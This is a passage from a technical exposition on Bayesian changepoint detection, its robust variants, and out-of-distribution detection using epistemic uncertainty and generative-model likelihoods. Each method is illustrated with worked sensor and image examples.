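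This calculation scores the reading of 5 under the new segment's forecast, as does *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018). Adams and MacKay's 2007 algorithm scores the reading under the old runs for both growth and reset. Its run length 0 means that a change comes after the latest reading, and with a constant hazard this always has probability exactly h. The odds of 95 to 1 still appear at the same moment, but on run length 1. The two versions give the same forecasts, but a program that uses the 2007 recursion and waits for the probability of run length 0 to rise will never report a change.

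A very vague prior makes the detector less sensitive. With a prior standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 10, the odds after a reading of 5 are about even, because such a wide prior gives every particular reading a low density. Smaller jumps also take longer to detect. It takes about five readings for a change at the true time to become more probable than no change if the mean moves to 2, and 80 to 90 readings if it moves to 0.5.

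Adams and MacKay tried the method on three real datasets. The first contains magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, where jumps in the mean mark new layers of rock. The drops in run length matched the visible jumps. The second contains daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, modelled with a variance that jumps. The third records British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, modelled with a rate that jumps. For these two datasets, they marked historical events on the plots, such as the 1973 oil embargo and the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. The three examples illustrate the method but include no error rates or comparisons with other methods.

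The number of possible run lengths grows with the stream, and so does the computation needed at each step. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable run lengths, for example a tail with a total probability below 0.0001. The average computation per reading then depends on the typical run length instead of the length of the whole stream.

### Outliers that look like changes

The odds of 95 to 1 came from a single reading, so a faulty reading of 5 sets off the same alarm as a real jump. If the next reading is 0, the old run has 85% of the weight again, and after a second 0 it has 96%. The false alarm is brief as long as the algorithm has kept the old run, but a version that saves memory by keeping only the most probable run length cannot return to it.

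More extreme outliers have a lasting effect. Suppose the faulty reading is 10 and the next 1,000 readings are all close to 0. Two changepoints, one before the outlier and one after it, are then about 10¹³ times as probable as no change. The algorithm never returns to the old run and has to learn the mean again from scratch.

Noise with heavier tails is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on the model. For regressions with unknown noise variance, Knoblauch and colleagues argue that it has little effect on the alarm, because it raises the density of an outlier under a new segment as well as under the old one. In the sensor example the noise scale is known, and replacing the normal noise with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom shifts the odds from 95 to 1 for a change to about 19 to 1 against. A reading of 20 would still favour a change by about 6 to 1. Knoblauch and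 colleagues also object that heavy-tailed models let rare outliers inflate the forecast variance for all the ordinary data.

Their own method replaces the log of each forecast density f in the run-length update with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}f(x)^{\beta} - \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz.$$

As β approaches 0, this expression becomes the ordinary log density, apart from a constant that cancels. (The related losses in the previous section used a different scale, on which the ordinary case was β = 1.) Unlike the log density, the expression levels off as a reading moves away from the forecast. With β = 0.15, a reading of 5 multiplies the odds of a change by 28 instead of 23,600, which leaves them at about 9 to 1 against. No single reading can multiply the odds by more than about 75, and a change becomes more probable than not only above a factor of 249. A second reading of 5 brings the odds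 to about 12 to 1 in favour, so detecting a real jump takes one extra reading. Knoblauch and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Bayesian linear regression, under conditions on β, the hazard rate and the forecast variance.

A second β limits the influence of outliers on the parameters within each segment. The resulting distribution over the parameters has no closed form, so the method approximates it with the closest member of a convenient family of distributions for every run length it keeps. The method also adjusts both values of β as data arrive to reduce prediction error.

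Knoblauch and colleagues tested the method on the well data with the outliers left in, whereas most earlier studies had removed them first. The standard algorithm's most probable run length dropped to zero 145 times, and treating each drop as a changepoint gave a false discovery rate above 90%. Searching for the most probable set of changepoints overall was more careful but still counted eight outliers as changes. The robust version counted none and reduced the squared prediction error by 10%. It took up to half a second to process each reading.

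They also analysed nitrogen oxide levels at 29 stations in London. The robust version found one changepoint, which coincided with the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003, while the standard version again had a false discovery rate above 90%. False discovery rates are less certain for real data than for simulations because nobody knows all the true changes. The robust version also raised the average likelihood of the next observation by 10%, which can be measured without knowing the true changes.

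*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) reduces the computation needed by changing how each segment's parameters are estimated. Its loss compares the slope of the model's log density with that of the data's log density, and gives less weight to readings far from the bulk of the data. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, centred on standard normal data, a reading of 5 gets a weight of 1/26. For many common models with a suitable prior, the posterior is exactly normal (or a normal cut off at a boundary) and can be updated with simple algebra. On the well data, the method found almost the same changes as the β version in about a tenth of the time. In one dimension, it was as fast as the standard algorithm.

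In ten simulations, each with 600 readings, six changepoints and 2% outliers, 91% of the changes the new method declared were real, compared with 60% for the standard algorithm. The new method found 88% of the true changes, and the standard algorithm found 83%. The average delay was 1.64 readings for the new method and 1.05 for the standard one. Ten runs are too few to tell whether this difference is real, but Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness causes no delay. In all the experiments, they chose the centre of the weighting from the full dataset, which would not be available in a live stream. They report that the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

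One of their real examples shows that whether an event counts as an outlier or a change depends on the user. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by about 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard algorithm declared three changepoints that day and the robust one declared none. Ignoring the fall makes sense for someone tracking the market's general level, but a trader active during those minutes might well want to be alerted.

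### Five choices behind a tracking method

Forgetting and changepoint detection belong to a larger family of methods. In *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024) present a framework called BONE, which describes each method by five choices. The first is a model of how the parameters produce an observation, such as a linear regression or a neural network. The second is an auxiliary variable that records the state of change, such as the run length. The third is a conditional prior, the distribution assumed for the parameters before the next observation, given the auxiliary variable. The last two are algorithms, one for updating the parameters and one for weighting the possible values of the auxiliary variable.

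| Method | Auxiliary variable | Parameters before the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes | None | Current posterior |
| Added variance | None | Current posterior, slightly widened |
| Changepoint detection | Run length | Posterior from the current run, or the original prior after a change |
| Hybrid | Most probable run length only | Blend of the current posterior and the original prior, or a full reset |
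| Bayes with Adaptive Memory | Set of relevant past data | Posterior from that set |

Duran-Martin and colleagues combined these parts into a new hybrid method. It computes the probability ν that the current run continues. If ν is above a threshold, the new prior mean is ν times the current mean plus (1 − ν) times the original prior mean, and the variance is blended similarly. Otherwise, the parameters return to the original prior. A mild surprise therefore causes partial forgetting, while a severe one causes a complete reset.

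In the comparisons, how well a method performed depended on the kind of change. In one test, a small neural network predicted electricity demand an hour ahead from March 2017 to November 2020. A changepoint detector that kept only one run length reset about twice a day until the COVID-19 lockdown of March 2020. It then stopped resetting and adapted slowly. Duran-Martin and colleagues suggest that the changes after the lockdown were not abrupt enough to trigger a reset. The hybrid and the method that adds variance adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole period.

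The hybrid also did best when the parameters of a simulated classifier rotated steadily, even when the changepoint detector could keep more run lengths. When the parameters drifted slowly and occasionally jumped, the changepoint detector had the highest error of the four methods if it kept only one run length, but lower error than the hybrid if it could keep more than three. The memory limit therefore partly explains its poor result in that test.

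A method can also forecast well without finding the correct changepoints. In 100 simulations of curves made of joined segments, the hybrid had the lowest prediction error but detected far too few changepoints. Another method detected about the right number but had a higher prediction error.

A further simulation combined jumps with extreme noise. Until the first jump, standard changepoint detection had a higher error than plain Bayes because it kept resetting after outliers. A version that gives less weight to large errors did best over 30 runs. Duran-Martin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, further develops that version's robust filter, which needs about as much computation as standard filters.

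### Regimes that return

Changepoint detection discards what it learned about a segment once the segment ends. This is wasteful if old conditions come back, as they do with seasons or with two coins that keep alternating. Bayes with Adaptive Memory, the method of Nassar and colleagues, stores all past data and decides which batches to use. Each stored batch Dⱼ gets a weight wⱼ of 0 or 1, and together the weights W define a prior for the new batch:

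$$p(\theta \mid W) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{j} p(D_j \mid \theta)^{w_j}.$$

The method looks for the W that maximizes the probability of the new batch minus an optional penalty, which grows as the prior given by W moves away from the original prior. With t − 1 stored batches, there are 2^(t−1) possible choices of W, so the method uses a greedy search instead of checking them all.

Suppose the sensor's memory holds 50 readings around 0 and 50 around 5, and the next reading is 5. The predictive density of this reading is 0.018 if the prior uses all the stored readings, 0.035 if it uses none, and 0.395 if it uses only those around 5. After this reading, the posterior standard deviation is 0.14 with the last prior, compared with 1.0 with the prior that uses no stored readings.

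The method's estimates can be biased and overconfident because it uses the new data twice, first to choose the memories and then to update the posterior. If the reading were 6.5 by chance, the best fit would come from old readings that also happened to be high, making the estimate too high and too certain. Large batches reduce this problem, and the penalty is meant to limit it when batches are small. In a simulation where a probability rose and fell between 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty made the estimates smoother but less certain. Plain Bayes settled on the average with very little uncertainty, and changepoint detection followed the probability with a slight delay.

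Memory helped most in a simulated control task, where a cart had to swing up a pole while the strength of gravity occasionally changed. When a familiar gravity returned, Bayes with Adaptive Memory recovered good performance quickly, while changepoint detection had to learn the dynamics again. Combining the two worked about as well as memory alone, but took about 5 memory searches instead of 60 because it searched only after detecting a change.

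In another experiment, Nassar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits rotated by various angles. Memory raised its accuracy on new rotations from 55% to 72%. However, the memory method also received ten labelled examples of each new rotation, while the ordinary regression was not adapted to them, so the gain is not due to memory alone. The method also needs more storage as the stream grows, a problem they leave to future work.

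### What every tracker fixes in advance

All these methods still have fixed priors, although the priors now cover possible histories as well as parameter values. A discount fixes how fast old data lose relevance. A constant hazard makes a change equally likely at every moment, and the prior for new segments determines which parameter values are possible after a change. Bayes with Adaptive Memory can combine old data in new ways, but only within the same likelihood. Some versions of changepoint detection allow each segment to have a different model family, but the modeller has to list the families beforehand.

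Suppose the sensor's readings change from a single normal distribution around 0 to the two-peaked distribution of the previous section, with half of them around −3 and half around 3. Each segment in the model can have only one peak, so the model can either treat the new readings as one long segment around 0 or start a new segment every time they switch from one peak to the other. With a hazard of 1/250 and a prior standard deviation of 10, each new reading doubles the odds of the second explanation on average. The algorithm therefore keeps reporting changes, although the process changed only once.

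## Flagging unfamiliar inputs by the model's own uncertainty

Changepoint detection checks forecasts against later observations, but the correct diagnosis for an X-ray often arrives too late for that. A popular alternative uses the model's epistemic uncertainty. The hypotheses with substantial posterior weight all fit the training data about equally well, so they should agree on inputs similar to that data, but they may disagree on very different ones. If they do, their disagreement can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, and building the detector requires no examples of such inputs.

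### Separating disagreement from noise

A classifier's forecast can be uncertain because its hypotheses disagree or because each of them is unsure. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the total uncertainty and splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The averages are over the posterior. The left side is the entropy of the predictive distribution. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which measures how much we would learn from the correct label about which hypothesis is right.

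Suppose a model averages the forecasts of two equally weighted hypotheses, and the only possible diagnoses are pneumonia and heart failure. For a blurred chest X-ray, both hypotheses give each diagnosis a probability of 1/2, so the averaged forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For a knee X-ray, one hypothesis gives pneumonia a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 1/2 for each diagnosis, with a total entropy of 1 bit, but each hypothesis has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. Only the epistemic part distinguishes the knee from the blurred chest. But if both hypotheses gave the knee a 0.99 probability of pneumonia, the epistemic part would be zero and the total entropy only 0.08 bits, so neither score would flag the knee as unfamiliar.

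### A model that is uncertain away from its data

Gaussian processes show how the idea can work. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, here with mean 0. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

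where the length scale ℓ determines how far apart two inputs must be before their values become nearly independent.

Suppose there is one measurement, y = f(x₁) plus normal noise with variance s². Using cy to predict f(x) leaves an error with variance

$$k(x,x) - 2c\,k(x,x_1) + c^2\left(k(x_1,x_1)+s^2\right).$$

This is smallest when c = k(x, x₁)/(k(x₁, x₁) + s²). For jointly normal variables, the error that remains is independent of y, so its variance is the posterior variance of f(x):

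$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+s^2}.$$

With several measurements, the same argument gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x) \mid D] = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x,$$

where the vector **k**ₓ holds the covariances between f(x) and the function's values at the training inputs, and the matrix K holds the covariances among those values. The measured outputs do not appear in the formula, so for a given kernel and noise level the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

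Let ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.01, with training inputs at −5 and 5. Before any data, the standard deviation of f is 1 everywhere. At x = 4.9, the covariance with the value at 5 is 0.995, so the posterior variance is 1 − 0.990/1.01 ≈ 0.020 and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. At x = 0, the covariance with each training value is 0.000004, so the standard deviation stays at 1.00.

D'Angelo and Henning compare the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training input and adds up the bumps. The Gaussian process starts from a constant variance and subtracts something similar, so its uncertainty is low where training inputs are dense and high elsewhere.

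### A model that is most certain where it has no data

We can replace the Gaussian process with straight lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, and keep the same two inputs and noise. If the prior on w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + 50/0.01) = 1/5,001, so the standard deviation of f(x) is about 0.014|x|. It is 0.07 at the training inputs, 0.71 at x = 50 and exactly 0 at x = 0. A detector based on this uncertainty would treat 0 as the most familiar input possible, although the nearest training input is five units away. The uncertainty is 0 there because every line in the prior passes through the origin.

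D'Angelo and Henning make the point with an even smaller prior, which contains only two functions, g and h. The functions differ at every input, and g generates the data on a limited range. Once there is enough data to identify g, the epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far outside that range. For instance, if g is always 0, h is always 1 and the noise has variance 1, 20 observations typically favour g by about 22,000 to 1. The standard deviation across the two hypotheses is then about 0.007 at every input. Although the model is correctly specified and the inference is exact, the uncertainty disappears because the prior contains too few functions that fit the training data but differ elsewhere.

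### What a neural network's prior contains

A Bayesian neural network has its prior on the weights. This prior and the network's architecture together determine how probable each function is, so being able to represent a huge variety of functions does not by itself protect the network from this problem.

D'Angelo and Henning studied this prior by using a result that Radford Neal published in 1996. With suitably scaled weights, a Bayesian network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. Inference is then exact for regression with normal noise, and the kernel depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. For the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), and one hidden layer, the kernel is

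$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\vartheta + (\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta\big),$$

$$k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^\top x'}{d}, \qquad \cos\vartheta = \frac{k_0(x,x')}{\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}}.$$

Here d is the number of inputs, and σ_w² and σ_b² set the prior variances of the weights and biases. The kernel depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, not just on their distance. The prior variance also changes with the input. With one input and both variances set to 1, the prior standard deviation of f is 1.2 at x = 0 and 3.7 at x = 5. The comparison with a density estimate therefore does not hold. A cosine activation, by contrast, gives almost a squared-exponential kernel, except near the origin. Networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near a centre, also give almost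 a squared-exponential kernel, as long as the inputs are small compared with the spread of the centres.

D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, to check whether they behave like infinitely wide ones. On 20 training points in two clusters, the uncertainty of moderately wide networks already resembled that of their infinite counterparts. In a second test, with training points in two concentric rings, only the squared-exponential kernel and the radial basis network were uncertain both in the empty centre and between the rings.

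The advantage largely disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images at a time, and averaged the results over five pairs of digits. With clothing images as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.995 for the one-layer ReLU kernel and between 0.893 and 0.990 for the squared-exponential kernel, depending on the length scale. With the other eight digits, the ReLU kernel scored 0.884 and the best squared-exponential kernel 0.892, a difference much smaller than the variation between pairs. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images, and some OOD images were closer to the training images than some test images of the two training digits were. A ReLU network can therefore detect unfamiliar images well in practice, but D'Angelo and Henning find no theoretical reason to expect this.

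They also argue that generalisation and detection can conflict. Their example compares a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one on data that follow a sine wave. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on test data (0.014 compared with 0.029), but it was also confident far beyond the training range, because assuming that the function repeats rules out the hypotheses that would disagree there. Whether this confidence is a fault depends on the model's purpose. If the wave continues, the predictions are correct and only the detection of unfamiliar inputs suffers, but if it stops, the model will be confidently wrong. A single constructed example can show that the conflict is possible, but not how common it is.

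### Weights that the data never constrain

Disagreement away from the data can also spoil predictions that a simpler model would get right. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, investigated a surprising earlier result. On small, heavily pixelated photographs, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network of the same design. On the original photographs, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points.

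Their explanation starts with the corner pixels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These pixels are always black, with value 0, so the weights that multiply them in the first layer of a fully connected network have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats each weight independently, the posterior of these weights is the same as their prior, however many digits the network is trained on. Ordinary training looks for the single most probable set of weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. A normal prior peaks at zero, so the MAP solution sets these weights to zero, and the corner pixels don't affect the network's output.

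The difference matters when noise gives those pixels nonzero values. Suppose 100 of them take the value 1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The sum entering a hidden unit then varies across posterior samples with a standard deviation of 1. These sums average to zero, but the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so a unit whose input would otherwise be 0 has an average output of about 0.4. The disturbances then pass through the later layers. In a model that is linear in its parameters, they would cancel in the average prediction.

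Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, provided the first-layer weights have independent normal priors with equal variance. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, the condition is that such a sum is constant across all the small patches. The team tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The Bayesian network lost accuracy, while the MAP network was very robust. When the noise was along the directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

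The next table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST. The mean-field version approximates the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

| Test images | MAP | Bayesian, accurate sampling | Bayesian, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
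| Stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The cruder approximation was more robust than accurate sampling, especially to noise and changes in brightness. Izmailov and colleagues explain that independent distributions over the weights often cannot match the true posterior along a direction that combines many weights, so they miss some of its harmful spread. Good results with an approximate method are therefore weak evidence of how the exact posterior would behave.

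Izmailov and colleagues argue that high uncertainty about the altered images is a mistake, because the images are often still easy to recognise. They therefore reject the objection that a detector should be uncertain about such images and that low accuracy on them does not matter if it is. The Bayesian network's stated probabilities were not reliably better than MAP's either. For the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, they were worse in both log-likelihood and calibration, which measures how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

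Their remedy is to replace the prior on the first-layer weights with

$$w \sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. If a direction never varies in training, the weights along it have a prior variance of only ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, which Izmailov and colleagues consider legitimate. It clearly improved robustness for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, particularly to noise. It helped much less with a convolutional network on MNIST, and on low-contrast photographs the Bayesian network was still worse than MAP.

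This prior also makes such changes harder to detect. If a lit corner pixel barely affects the prediction of any hypothesis, it also barely affects how much those predictions differ. This is useful when the modeller wants the network to ignore noise in the corners, but it is a drawback when the modeller wants an alarm if the scanner develops a fault there.

### Does more data help or hurt?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection, because it vanishes with unlimited training data while OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they added a new final layer to an image network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only that layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the layer's posterior with a normal distribution. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance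 of the MAP solution.

The argument about unlimited data does not hold for every model. In the earlier examples, 100 times as many measurements at −5 and 5 would reduce the straight-line model's standard deviation at x = 50 from 0.71 to 0.07, but the Gaussian process's would stay at 1.00 at x = 0. The weights on the corner pixels would also keep their prior spread. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the range of the data can remain even with infinite data. Contraction is a risk for a detector when the same parameters control predictions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as in a final layer with fixed features.

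Even then, the damage depends on the score. Suppose a two-class model gives an unfamiliar image log-odds of 4 for one class, with a posterior standard deviation of 6, and gives an ambiguous but familiar image log-odds of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaged over the posterior, the probability of the favoured class is about 0.74 for the unfamiliar image and 0.87 for the familiar one, so the unfamiliar image correctly looks less certain. With 100 times as much data, both standard deviations fall to a tenth and the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.88, so the unfamiliar image now looks more certain. The epistemic part of the entropy shrinks for both images but remains more than ten times as large for the unfamiliar one. A score based on that part alone could still rank them correctly, although a threshold chosen before the data were added would no longer work.

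With small training sets, Bayesian scores can have a large advantage. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained an ordinary network and a mean-field Bayesian one on up to 5,000 MNIST images. They tested both on clothing, letters in various fonts, Japanese characters and characters from 50 alphabets. Averaging their results over these four OOD datasets gives the following AUROCs:

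| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, total entropy | Bayesian network, epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian network's lead in total entropy fell from 0.39 to 0.16 as the training set grew, which fits the idea that averaging over hypotheses helps most when many of them fit the data. But its own AUROC rose, whereas detection got worse in Li and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the MNIST networks learned their features from the training images, so more images both improved the features and narrowed the posterior. Li and colleagues had fixed the features in advance, so more data only narrowed the posterior. Neither experiment shows what would happen to a network trained from scratch on millions of images.

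The advantage on MNIST may not come entirely from epistemic uncertainty. With 500 training images, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%, so the prior had also made it a better classifier. The ordinary network's entropy was also an unusually weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.15 on the characters from 50 alphabets. A score based on the distance between the same network's outputs for new and training images reached 0.99 on those characters.

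The advantage was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Raina and Schmah used 5,000 training images and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.912 for the Bayesian network's total entropy and 0.905 for the ordinary network's entropy. The epistemic part alone scored only 0.687. Raina and Schmah attribute this to their use of a simple normal prior instead of the mixture of two normals they used for MNIST. However, the images, architecture and pre-training also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

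### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. It averages their predictions as if they were samples from a posterior and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues expect more data to make ensembles, among other methods, worse at detection, but the final-layer experiment used a normal approximation around one solution and did not test an ensemble.

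The disagreement comes from training runs that end at different solutions, unlike in a Bayesian network. If ten straight lines through the origin start with different slopes and train on the same measurements, all ten end at the slope with the smallest squared error, so they agree perfectly even at x = 50, where the Bayesian version has a standard deviation of 0.71. Neural networks usually keep some disagreement because their training can end at many solutions.

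Ensembles avoid much of the damage that Izmailov and colleagues found, because each member is roughly a MAP solution, with weights close to zero on unchanging pixels. On MNIST images with altered brightness or added fog, an ensemble of ten convolutional networks stayed above 90% accuracy, while one of the Bayesian convolutional networks did no better than guessing. This robustness depends on training with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights on unchanging pixels stay at their random starting values, which differ between members. A lit corner pixel would then make the members disagree, which would help detect unfamiliar inputs but could make the predictions worse.

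## Flagging inputs to which a generative model gives low probability

A detector based on epistemic uncertainty misses a knee X-ray if every plausible hypothesis classifies it as pneumonia. An alternative is to ignore the labels and train a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) over whole images. If all the training images are chest X-rays, one would expect the model to assign a low density to a knee X-ray.

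In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting any input whose density falls below a threshold, which the user can set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This works well for a single measurement. If healthy body temperatures are normally distributed with mean 37°C and standard deviation 0.4°C, the rule accepts temperatures from 36.2 to 37.8°C and rejects the rest. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and for many years nobody could estimate its density well enough to try the rule, a problem that deep generative models seemed to solve.

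### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea mainly on Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. The list has a simple, fixed density p_z called the latent prior, usually a standard normal. The density of the image is then

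$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x.

Nalisnick et al. (2019) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it images from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Each image in both sets consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072, so a lower value means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers.

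The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause this result. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) similarly gave 2.958 bits to new clothing and 1.833 to handwritten digits. Models trained on celebrity faces or on the more varied photographs of ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

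The same problem occurred in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates an image from a smaller set of hidden variables. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap.

### Where samples from a high-dimensional model fall

The result is less surprising after a calculation with a much simpler model. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, so that each number in an image independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is

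$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2},$$

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers. For the model's own samples this sum averages 3,072, so the last term averages −1,536. Now suppose that unfamiliar data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Their sum of squares averages 768, so the last term averages −384. The unfamiliar data therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average than the model's own samples (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits). The samples' own scores have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them accepts practically all the unfamiliar data too.

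Yet the model would practically never generate such data. The data lie about 27.7 units from the origin, while the model's samples lie about 55.4 units away. The density is e¹¹⁵² times as high at the shorter distance, but a thin shell there has about e²¹²⁹ times less volume than an equally thin shell at the longer distance. The difference in volume outweighs the difference in density, so nearly all samples fall between 53 and 58 units from the origin.

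This shell is the model's typical set, the region where nearly all of its samples fall. Information theorists define it using the entropy H, which here is the average of −log p(x) over the model's samples. An input is typical if its −log p(x) is within a small tolerance of H. The origin has the highest density, but it lies far outside the typical set because its log density is 1,536 nats above the samples' average.

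Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that image models can give a high density to inputs they are very unlikely to generate. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high density, but its samples never look like them. The model trained on images of clothing gives an all-black image a higher density than any other input tested, but never generates one. Typicality explains how an input can have a high density and still be very improbable as a sample, but not why house numbers in particular have a high density.

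### Variance, complexity and architecture

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues had pointed to variance. If the training data p\* and the unfamiliar data q have the same mean, the average difference in log-likelihood is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big[C\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big],$$

where the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. For the standard normal model, C is minus the identity matrix and the formula gives exactly 1,152 nats. When C is negative in this way, data that vary less around the same mean get a higher likelihood.

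Without the volume term, Glow would have scored the house numbers (SVHN) slightly below the photographs (CIFAR-10), which is the desired order. To test whether this term was to blame, the researchers trained a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image, but the house numbers still got the higher likelihood. For this version, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the differences in variance for red, green and blue. Summed over all pixels, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. SVHN has the lower variance in every channel and the weights cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network has learned. Replacing the normal latent prior with a Laplace or logistic one would not change this prediction. Fading images of either kind towards grey raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

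In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the high likelihoods of some out-of-distribution images to the images' simplicity. They losslessly compressed images from 12 datasets and compared the compressed sizes with the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compression program. Compressed size alone distinguished house numbers from photographs about as badly as the likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

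They also simplified images of random noise by averaging ever larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at each step. Averaging noise also reduces its variance, so this experiment cannot separate complexity from variance. They also compared images in which every pixel is random with images that each have a single random colour. This comparison can separate the two, because a given pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, gave the single-colour images an average of 0.25 bits per dimension and the noise 8.22. The variance of individual pixels therefore does not fully explain the likelihood, which also depends on how well neighbouring pixels predict one another.

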